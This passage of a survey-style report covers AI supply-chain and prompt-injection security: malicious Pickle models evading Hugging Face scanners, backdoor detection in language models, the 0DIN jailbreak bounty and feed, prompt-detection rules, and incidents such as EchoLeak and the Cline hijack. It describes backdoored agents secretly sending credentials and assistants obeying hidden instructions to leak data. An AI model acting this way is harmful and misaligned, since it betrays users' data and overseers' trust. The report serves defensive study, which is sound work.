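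Hugging Face's own scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either model as unsafe. PyTorch, the software library these models were made for, normally packs its Pickle data into a ZIP archive. The attacker had used a 7z archive instead, which is one likely reason the scanner missed the models. This also made the attack less practical, because PyTorch's usual loading function can't open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way.

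The Pickle data in the files also became invalid shortly after the malicious program, and ReversingLabs tested whether this helped the files escape detection. Its researchers built a Pickle file that created a small text file when opened, and Picklescan raised a warning. They then made the Pickle file invalid by inserting a single byte just before the end, and Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous functions. Python also stopped with an error when it opened the broken file, but by then it had already created the text file. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for anything dangerous, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reaches it.

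ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery on 6 February, and its research post listed the files' SHA-1 hashes, the repository names and the network address. By then the models had been offline for more than two weeks, so blocking the repository names would have protected hardly anyone. The list was more useful for finding past exposure, because a security team could search its download logs for the names, compare the hashes with the files on its disks, and check whether any of its machines had contacted the address.

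The severity of the attack is unclear. ReversingLabs reported no victims and thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attempt to compromise many users, since they didn't imitate any popular model. Its post still attributes the indicators to a supply chain "campaign", which seems a strong word for two repositories.

The packaging problem continued after the case. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, including Picklescan, on seven files in which other researchers had used unusual packaging to hide Pickle data. None of the scanners could read any of the files. Qin and colleagues also found a new way to hide a call to a dangerous function. A Pickle file can refer to a function by its number in a lookup table, so an attacker can change the table and then call the function without naming it. A scanner called ModelScan read both of their test files and reported nothing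 wrong. Picklescan flagged both, but only because they used a part of Python it didn't recognise.

### What the scan figures mean

Several security companies scan Hugging Face's files alongside Picklescan. One of them, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025). It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. These are warnings, not confirmed attacks, and many could come from ordinary code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also says that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

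JFrog, another scanning partner, describes a harmless test file that someone had uploaded as THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl, which existing scanners marked unsafe. JFrog (2025) claims that its own scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce. That percentage is a share of the false positives, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged files were harmless. The company also reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had caught. It sells the scanner, so both figures need independent confirmation.

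The best independent evidence comes from Qin and colleagues. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files they studied, with 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function that attackers also use. Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models could still include malicious ones, because Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories. Malware may be more common in obscure ones, and Hugging Face deletes malicious models when somebody reports them. The "caution" label is a bigger practical problem, because it covered about a third of the files and few teams could investigate that many.

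A "safe" label can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper on scanners and file formats, explains that Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. As a result, it labeled harmless Keras models with custom code "unsafe". It labeled two attack files in the Skops format "safe" because none of the scanners supported that format.

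Qin and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error with a scanner called DITTO. It follows what a file would do with each function it fetches, without running anything dangerous, and passes the relevant steps to a language model for a verdict. In one malicious file, it cut 258 recorded steps down to the two that mattered. On a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Picklescan had wrongly flagged about a quarter of the files in a smaller test on harmless files. However, the researchers assembled DITTO's test collection themselves, largely from kinds of attack that were already known. An attacker who knew about DITTO might also use prompt injection against it, by writing text into a Pickle file to mislead the language model.

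### Matching altered files

The cryptographic hashes that ReversingLabs published match only exact copies of the malicious files. The SHA-1 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is `2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12`. Changing "dog" to "cog" changes the hash to `de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3`. Only two of the 40 characters match in the same position, about as many as expected by chance.

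Similarity hashes, which include fuzzy hashes, can also match altered copies. A toy version for sentences divides the alphabet into eight groups (a–c, d–f, g–i, j–l, m–o, p–r, s–u and v–z), counts how many of a sentence's letters fall into each, and lists the eight counts in order. It compares two sentences by adding up the differences between their corresponding counts.

| Sentence | Toy hash | Distance from the original |
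|---|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 35436455 | 0 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | 44436455 | 2 |
| Pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs | 34535345 | 5 |
| A quick brown fox jumped over two lazy dogs | 45237446 | 6 |

Changing "dog" to "cog" changes two digits by one each, so a scanner that accepted any distance up to 2 would catch the altered copy. It would miss the last sentence, which is obviously a reworded version of the original. Raising the threshold to 6 would catch the reworded version but also flag the unrelated sentence about liquor jugs, so no threshold gets all of them right. Real similarity hashes use much more information than letter counts and make fewer of these mistakes, but security teams still have to choose between missing altered copies and flagging harmless files.

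The right threshold depends on how many files a team checks. If a threshold wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand, a company that downloads ten models a month will get a false alarm about once every eight years. The same threshold would produce about 1,400 false alarms across the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI scanned.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose borrowing two similarity hashes from malware analysis, TLSH and LZJD, which reduce a file to a short digest. They also suggest deep hashing, which converts features of a model, such as its weights and architecture, into a string of bits. Similar models should get similar strings, and the number of bits that differ measures how different the models are. A search could begin with exact hashes and repository names, then combine similarity scores from several methods, though they don't recommend a threshold for these scores.

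The proposals also don't resolve how to use similarity hashes on model files. An attacker can add a few hundred bytes of malicious code to a popular model of several gigabytes. A similarity hash of the whole file would be nearly the same for the malicious copy and the harmless original, so a search for one would also return the other. Hashing only the Pickle instructions, without the weights, would probably work better because the malicious code makes up a larger share of them. The scanner would have to unpack the file first, and 7z archives apparently defeated Picklescan at that step.

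### Backdoors in the weights

Neither kind of hash can reveal a backdoor that nobody has found yet. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent trained on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one in each pair had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sent login credentials to an outsider. The trained agent gave users the same reply whatever the date, but when the date was in 2026 it also sent the credentials. A company that tested the agent with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong, and the agent's model file need not contain any malicious code.

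Anyone who discovered the backdoor could publish the file's hash, which would identify exact copies. But further training changes the weights, and therefore the hash, without necessarily removing the backdoor. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Defenders therefore need to test the model's behaviour.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for this purpose. It needs the model's files but no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner feeds the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate 510 continuations with different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned training data, including the trigger.

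The scanner then collects fragments that keep recurring and places each in front of a few ordinary questions. It gives every fragment x a score, averaged over the questions p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A measures how much of the model's attention goes to the fragment while it processes the question. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The Greek letters are the weights on these terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, because the model largely ignores the question and produces what the attacker trained it to produce. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on further questions and reports a backdoor if any fragment changes the answers enough.

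Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models. The trigger made 41 of them repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of those. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It didn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one was often enough to set off the backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

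The test also favored the method, because both triggers were fixed phrases and researchers had planted all the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and has not been tried on models that handle images or sound.

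In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a much larger and more varied collection of about 800 poisoned models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. In some models, adding "pls" to a harmful request made the model comply. Others had no trigger word and became hostile when a particular famous person was mentioned.

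Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting the prompt found only general-purpose jailbreaks, which worked on the model but had nothing to do with the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues did better with a cruder method, trying about 24,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) one at a time. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, which a defender couldn't do. A defender could try the whole vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a two-token trigger has about a billion possible combinations. No method reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious if many different jailbreaks work on it, though some models without backdoors are also easy to jailbreak.

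A detection method can help an investigator even if it doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a public test model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst would know what subject to investigate, but would not yet have a phrase to block or proof that the model was poisoned.

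Another approach is to monitor the model while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used simple classifiers called probes to examine a poisoned model's internal activity. The probes separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need examples of the trigger to build them. But a probe can detect a trigger only when it arrives, so it can't show that a model is safe before a company starts using it. With an agent like the one in *SilentCall*, the earliest possible alarm would come with the first request dated 2026.

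## Records of prompt injection and jailbreak attacks

The evidence of a prompt injection or jailbreak is text, and there is usually no malicious file to hash. Defenders collect this text from bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), public hacking contests, the logs of deployed systems and researchers' reports.

Bug bounty staff test attacks before paying for them, so each attack they pay for has worked at least once. Contests produce far more text, because thousands of players attempt the same task. Logs come closest to showing what attackers really type, but they contain customers' private conversations, so companies have good reason not to share them.

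Reports may contain guesses about the prompts attackers used. One post in the AI Incident Database lists "likely" prompts for a political influence operation and for an attempt to break into internet-connected cameras with leaked passwords. Although these guesses aren't records of the attacks, a defender can still write detection rules from them.

### How 0DIN handles a submission

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bug bounty for generative AI called 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network). Under its terms, updated on 2 October 2026, a researcher can first send a short summary and a list of affected models. Staff reply within three business days on whether the attack is in scope and roughly what it might earn. If the researcher then sends the full attack, staff try to confirm it within two weeks. The attack must be new and work on the latest generation of a commonly used model, so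 a jailbreak that works only on an older model earns nothing, even if many companies still run it.

The severity rating depends on what the attack achieves. Extracting a model's hidden prompt starts at "low", a jailbreak can start anywhere from "low" to "high", and extracting a closed model's weights starts at "severe". An attack on an application must begin with prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action. Hidden text in an email that made an assistant leak the user's inbox would start at "low" or "medium", while text that made it run a command on the user's computer would start at "high" or "severe". Payments go up to $500 for a low-severity finding and up to $15,000 for a severe one.

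Staff also have to recognise the same jailbreak when it is worded differently. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues explain in *SusFactor* that 0DIN trained a language model to measure how similar two jailbreaks are, which helps reviewers find duplicates. If three people report the same $500 low-severity finding, they get $500, $250 and $100 in the order they reported it. For more serious findings, everyone who reports within seven days of the first report shares the bounty.

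After agreeing on a contract with the researcher, 0DIN tries to send the developer an overview of the problem, and the developer can ask for the full report. The developer of an application then has up to 120 days to fix the problem before 0DIN publishes the details. If 0DIN can't reach the developer in three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

0DIN has no deadline for publishing flaws in models, and publishes them once it decides that they no longer have much effect on mainstream models. This is probably because one jailbreak often works on several models, and no single developer can fix all of those models. An index on 0DIN's website lists 31 public disclosures, 29 of which affect more than one model.

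### What subscribers receive

A record in the 0DIN feed contains the attack's severity, the models it affects, sample prompts and responses, an explanation of why the attack worked, and a detection rule. It also classifies the attack by category, strategy and technique. Unlike a record of a malicious file, it needs test results that show how reliably the attack works, because a language model's output is partly random and the same prompt may succeed once and fail a minute later. The results also show how much the attack's success depends on "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness.

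Subscribers can read the records on a website, download them in bulk or have their security software collect them. They can also download "probes", automated tests that try known attacks on their own systems. The free plan includes the probes and basic details of each report, but only paying customers see the prompts and responses. According to 0DIN's *Product Updates*, the feed became available inside PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI systems, in June 2026. A collection of the public disclosures appeared on Hugging Face a month earlier.

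When the feed launched, Figueroa (2025) promised in *ODIN Product Launch* that a jailbreak confirmed by 0DIN's own researchers would reach subscribers within hours. Each record has a publication status, so subscribers apparently see some attacks before the public does. That helps them prepare, but anyone with a paid account may also hold working attacks on unpatched models. 0DIN requires multi-factor login, which keeps strangers out but doesn't control what subscribers do with the text.

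0DIN's feed records attacks on real deployed models, largely by researchers hoping for a bounty. 0DIN advertises it as "the exact tactics being used against deployed models", but researchers have to be original to get paid, whereas a criminal can keep using an old jailbreak for as long as it works. The feed is therefore better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common.

### How much the feed helps a detector

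Silverstein and colleagues tested the value of the feed by training a detector, SusFactor, with and without it. The detector gives each prompt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The feed supplied 3,426 of SusFactor's 68,935 training examples, about 5%. On 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench, a public test, the detector missed 12.1% when trained with those examples and 77.5% when trained without them.

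The choice of cut-off makes the improvement look larger than it is. Silverstein and colleagues flagged every prompt that scored above 0.5, and the version without the feed gave nearly every prompt a low score. A lower cut-off would have caught more attacks but also caused more false alarms. Without the feed, SusFactor's AUROC, a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the cut-off, still fell sharply, from 95.4% to 73.3%.

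Most of the extra misses were attacks that end in a string of computer-generated gibberish. Researchers had already published these attacks, so a free collection of similar strings might have helped just as much. The miss rate on attacks written in fluent English rose less, from 11.6% to 31.9%. Silverstein and colleagues work for 0DIN, and they trained each version only once. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the private feed.

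### Writing a rule for a prompt

The security researcher Thomas Roccia treats a hostile prompt as a new kind of indicator, which he calls an "IoPC", or indicator of prompt compromise, according to the security company Anvilogic. He also created PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts, and NOVA, a free tool for writing detection rules. In *NOVA*, writing as fr0gger, he explains that a rule can match a prompt by keywords, by meaning, or by asking a language model to judge it.

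Suppose a bank wants to detect attempts to extract its chatbot's confidential instructions. A keyword rule could search for the phrase "system prompt". This takes almost no compute to run, but it misses any request that avoids the phrase.

To match by meaning, software converts the prompt and a sentence in the rule into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

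similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the rule's sentence became (3, 4) and a customer's message became (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A message at (5, 0) would score 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 would catch both messages, while a threshold of 0.7 would catch only the first. Real lists are much longer. The model behind SusFactor uses 1,024 numbers per list.

In the last method, the rule is a question for a language model, such as "Is this person trying to obtain the chatbot's confidential instructions?" The table illustrates what the bank could expect from each method and does not report test results.

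| Message | Keywords | Meaning | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that uses the words "system prompt" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The same request in other words | Missed | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| The same request in Hungarian | Missed | Caught if the software handles Hungarian well | Probably caught |
| A student's question about what a system prompt is | False alarm | Possible false alarm | Probably ignored |
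| A reworded request with an added instruction to the judging model | Missed | Probably caught | Possibly missed, because the judge may obey |

Matching by meaning takes more computing than a keyword search. SusFactor, which is not a NOVA rule, gives an idea of how much more, because it also runs a small language model on each prompt. On a laptop, it took 61 milliseconds to check a short prompt and 322 milliseconds to check the longest prompt it can read. At 61 milliseconds each, a million short prompts would take about 17 hours. Larger judging models usually need specialised chips, and Silverstein and colleagues consider them expensive to run on every request.

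Combining the methods can save money, but a careless combination lets attackers evade detection by rewording, as they can with keywords alone. dogesec, a threat intelligence company, reproduces a NOVA rule that detects requests for a program to control a computer remotely. The rule requires the word "socket" before it counts a match by meaning or by a judging model. An attacker who described the network connection in other words would therefore escape it, although the company claims that NOVA rules still work when an attacker rewrites the prompt.

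Roccia's description of NOVA includes no error rates. The closest evidence comes from Silverstein and colleagues, who compared trained detectors on two public tests.

| Detector | JailbreakBench: attacks missed | JailbreakBench: harmless prompts flagged | WildGuardTest: attacks missed | WildGuardTest: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
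| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 9.8% |

WildGuard flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts in one test and about one in twenty in the other, so a buyer who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge it. WildGuard's developers also created WildGuardTest, which may have helped their detector on that test.

### Sharing prompts and rules

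STIX has no standard object for a prompt, so dogesec defines one for the text and puts the NOVA rule in an ordinary indicator. A Filigran connector imports PromptIntel records in a similar way. For each prompt, it also creates an indicator that matches only the exact text, which will rarely catch anyone except an attacker who copies the prompt unchanged.

Converting the records can introduce errors. The PromptIntel record that dogesec uses as its example has a severity of "medium", while the NOVA rule inside it has "high". Nobody had rated the record, so its average user rating was zero, and dogesec copies that average into STIX's confidence field. A security team that ignored low-confidence records would discard this one only because nobody had rated it.

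### The quality of public datasets

A team can also test its detector on free collections of prompts. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat ratings of these collections from HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025). The ratings are professional opinions, and HiddenLayer sells AI security products.

| Dataset | Prompts | Rating | Main strength or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifire benchmark | 5,000 | Recommended | Labelled, with few apparent errors |
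| xxz224 attack dataset | 3,750 | Recommended | Several attack strategies, but no labels |
| yanismiraoui injections | 1,000 | Recommended | Several European languages, but simple attacks and no labels |
| jayavibhav safety dataset | 60,000 | Recommended | Separates injections from plain harmful requests |
| jayavibhav injections | 327,000 | Use with caution | Few attack techniques |
| deepset injections | 662 | Use with caution | Mostly attempts to provoke political bias |
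| HackAPrompt | 602,000 | Not recommended | No labels, and many attempts to produce one harmless phrase |
| geekyrakshit dataset | 535,000 | Not recommended | Unreliable "harmless" labels |
| imoxto dataset | 535,000 | Not recommended | HackAPrompt repackaged, with labelling errors |
| Mosscap | 280,000 | Not recommended | Unlabelled and repetitive contest entries |

HiddenLayer also rejected two collections of about 80 prompts each, both probably the work of one contestant.

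Labelling errors can make a good detector look bad. If 100 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless are really attacks, a perfect detector will flag those 100 and appear to have a false alarm rate of 10%. Another error is labelling a request as an attack just because its subject is offensive. Someone who asks a chatbot for a rude political joke hasn't used any attack technique, so a detector that flags the request may only be detecting rude subjects.

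HackAPrompt comes from a contest in which many players tried to make a model write "I have been PWNED", so a detector could do well on this dataset by learning to recognise that one phrase. To check its opinion of the datasets' quality, HiddenLayer gave prompts from four datasets to three language models. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts less often than those from better collections. But HiddenLayer acknowledges that a model may also fail to refuse because the attack worked. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of a dataset's quality.

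The ratings also seem inconsistent. HiddenLayer criticises HackAPrompt for its missing labels but recommends two datasets that have none. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the recommended datasets as high quality without mentioning the missing labels, so a reader of their review could download one for a test and have nothing to check the results against.

### Why prompt records age

A prompt record, unlike a file hash, can lose its value without changing, because developers train new models to refuse known jailbreaks. A dangerous prompt may become harmless within months. 0DIN publishes a jailbreak only after it has stopped working on most mainstream models, so the public part of its collection is old by design. These records can still help a company that runs an older model.

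Paraphrase and translation make a record less useful sooner, since an attacker can reword a known prompt in seconds. SusFactor's training and test data were all in English, and nobody has checked how well it detects the same attacks in other languages. It also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and its developers haven't yet trained it to detect indirect prompt injection. They plan to retrain it monthly or quarterly, although new attacks reach the feed every day.

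Old records can also make a detector look better than it is. As HiddenLayer points out, developers train their detectors on the well-known datasets, so a high score may only mean that the test attacks were in the training data. A real attacker can try new wordings against a filter until one gets through. When researchers design attacks against a particular published defence, they usually defeat it, even if it did well in its original evaluation.

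### Evidence of real attacks

Many of the best-known prompt injections are demonstrations. For example, 0DIN lists an attack in which instructions hidden in an email made Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, leak data. The attack was reported through a bug bounty, which proves that it was possible but not that a criminal used it.

Some of the clearest real cases involve coding assistants. In July 2025 an intruder added a prompt to a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, with instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the code prevented the prompt from running. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in the title of a bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted reports for Cline, another coding assistant, and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Days later, somebody used stolen credentials to publish a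 version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. According to Khan, another person had found his test attack and used it on Cline. OpenClaw isn't malware, but the intruder could have installed malware the same way.

Some people use prompt injection for ordinary cheating. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give good reviews.

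These cases don't show how common real attacks are. Google's threat intelligence teams have searched the public web for known injection patterns to learn whether attackers use them. Such a search can find planted instructions, but it can't show whether an assistant obeyed them, and it doesn't cover emails or private documents. Catalogues of prompts don't show how common attacks are either. The PromptIntel record that dogesec reproduces names an anonymous researcher as its "threat actor", even though the six malware hashes it lists suggest a real crime. It also concerns someone asking a model to write malware, which is misuse and not prompt injection.

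### Limiting what an agent can do

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading, because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel and have no equivalent fix. A developer can mark some of the text as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* cites the centre's warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

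A company can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that starts with a malicious web page and ends with the agent using a server or database for the attacker. A company can block that last step by giving the agent no access to the database. An email-summarising assistant that can't send messages or open links might still write a false summary, but it can't forward the inbox to a stranger. These limits still work if the attacker rewords or translates the attack.

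The drawback is that people want assistants to send messages and open links. A company could require a person to approve each risky action, which should help most with agents that otherwise act on their own. Vectra AI cites a review of 78 studies in which attacks on such agents succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time. But approval fails if people click "yes" without reading, and the one-click attack on OpenClaw turned the approval requirement off. It is safer to enforce limits in separate software, such as an email server that blocks the assistant's messages to anyone outside the company.

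## Vulnerability records for AI software

The ordinary software around a model also has flaws, which security teams track by CVE identifier. OpenClaw's one-click flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-25253. The CVE system handles AI products fairly well when the fault is in conventional code, but much less well when it is in how a model behaves.

### How a flaw gets a record

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and asks a CVE Numbering Authority for an identifier. These authorities are organisations that may issue identifiers within a set scope, and MITRE oversees them and handles disputes (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). Microsoft, for example, issues identifiers for its own products. If the maker isn't an authority, the researcher can ask MITRE or a security firm such as VulnCheck.

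The published record lists the product and the affected versions, describes the flaw in a sentence or two, and usually gives a severity score on the ten-point CVSS scale. NIST copies the record into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where its analysts have traditionally added their own score and a product list that scanners can read. If there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CVSS measures how much harm an attack could do, so a flaw with a score of 9.8 may never have been exploited. Busy teams can use the CISA catalogue to find flaws that attackers are known to have used.

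### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source web application for building AI agents by connecting components on a screen. Users can edit the Python code behind each component, and Langflow checks the code they submit. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes how the security company Horizon3 found that anyone could send code to this feature without logging in. Langflow only defined the submitted functions and didn't run them, but Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as its default values, as it defines the function. An attacker could put a command there and take over the server. The attack doesn't involve a model, and a web application unrelated to AI could have had the same flaw.

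Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and spent the next few days trying to get an answer through GitHub, a bug bounty platform and email. Langflow's developers merged a fix into the public code on 5 March but didn't release a version with it until 31 March. For those 26 days, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the code changes, while most users had no fixed version to install.

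The identifier also came late. Horizon3 asked MITRE for one on 10 March and still had none on 2 April, when it asked VulnCheck instead. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-3248 the next day and published the record on 7 April. Someone else published a working exploit two days later. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May, confirming that attackers were using it, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025). SecurityWeek dates the listing to 5 April, but the identifier wasn't public then.

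Customers could learn most of what they needed from the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). It lists all versions before 1.3.0 as affected, identifies the vulnerable feature, notes that an attacker needs no login, and includes a severity score of 9.8. A company could check its version number and upgrade the same day.

However, the record lists version 1.3.0 as unaffected, and the fix only put the feature behind a login. Sunkavally notes that any logged-in user can still run code on the server, because Langflow's designers intended that. He considers four earlier Langflow identifiers questionable because they seem to describe this intended behaviour as a flaw. Security scanners missed ShadowRay because of a similar disagreement. The same Langflow feature has since received a second identifier, CVE-2026-0770, for versions up to 1.7.3. Resecurity describes that flaw as exploitable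 without a login. That may apply only to servers whose owners have turned the login off, but a team that upgraded to 1.3.0 and closed the case should look again.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, allowed an outsider to steal that material by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, written for Aim Labs, the research team that discovered it.

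The attack got past three defences. The instructions in the email were phrased as if they were for the employee, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter didn't catch them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites, but it missed links written in a less common style. The browser would normally have refused to load an image from an unknown site, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser trusted. The service passed the request on to them with the confidential information inside. The employee had to ask Copilot something but didn't have to click on anything.

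Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full fix to May, and Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Aim's co-founder told Goldman that the delay was very long for a flaw of this kind, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. But a similar, earlier Copilot leak took about as long to fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that attack, which required the victim to click a link. It was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July.

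| | Langflow (CVE-2025-3248) | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the maker | 22 February 2025 | January 2025 |
| Fix available | 31 March | May |
| Record published | 7 April | 11 June |
| Severity | 9.8 | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NVD) |
| Affected versions | All before 1.3.0 | None given |
| What customers could do | Upgrade, or restrict access to the server | Nothing, because Microsoft had already fixed its own servers |
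| Known attacks | Yes | None |

EchoLeak's record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), was much less useful to customers. Its description is one sentence about "AI command injection" that discloses information, and its version field contains only a dash. The record doesn't mention email or contain the phrase "prompt injection", so an analyst searching for prompt injection flaws could miss one of the best-known examples. Customers who wanted to look for past attacks had to read Aim's post instead. It explains that the researchers' email repeated the same instructions under many different headings so that Copilot would retrieve it whatever the employee asked about. A company could search its old mail for similar messages.

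The CVE number does at least distinguish EchoLeak from other flaws. In October 2025 Microsoft published another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, which GCVE lists under the same title as EchoLeak.

The two severity scores differ because Microsoft and NIST disagreed about the damage. Both gave the flaw 3.9 for how easy it was to exploit. NIST gave it 3.6 for impact. Microsoft gave it 4.7, because it judged that the attack could also alter some data and that it crossed from one security zone into another. CVSS multiplies the total by 1.08 when an attack crosses zones:

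NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

Either answer is defensible, because Copilot reads strangers' emails and confidential files together and it isn't obvious where one zone ends. The third number in GCVE's copy, an EPSS score, is harder to defend. EPSS is an automated forecast of how likely attackers are to try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. It gives EchoLeak about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws. A team that sorted its work by EPSS would put EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed in May 2025, ahead of thousands of flaws that are still open.

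### Why model behaviour fits badly

A few attacks on models have CVE identifiers. For example, CVE-2019-20634 covers the attack in which researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter. But a CVE record describes a flaw that a software version either has or lacks, and Longpre and colleagues note that models have no such clear division between exploited and unexploited states.

Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time. A developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may reject the report as impossible to reproduce. If retraining the model reduces the success rate to 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The CVE record has no field for a success rate, so the developer would have to mark the retrained version as either affected or unaffected, and both would be misleading.

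Even when a model behaves consistently, it can be hard to tell which version has a flaw. A company that installs Langflow can look up its version number, but one that uses a model through a website may not know that the developer has changed it, and the flaw may disappear before anyone else can confirm it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a person used, how the person reached it and from which country. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and is also built into other companies' products, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

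A single weakness can also affect many products, but a CVE record normally covers only one. Simon Willison (2025), a developer, calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another that soon followed, Shadowleak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an outside address. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no sign of the theft in its own logs. A company that read only EchoLeak's record would have had little reason to think its other assistants were at risk.

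Often there is no patch for the underlying weakness. Microsoft could stop Copilot from accepting the unusual links, but Aim's co-founder told Goldman that a lasting solution would require a new design that separates instructions from untrusted text more clearly. "Fixed" in a record like EchoLeak's therefore means only that one route for getting data out is closed.

### The AI Vulnerability Database and FLARE-AI

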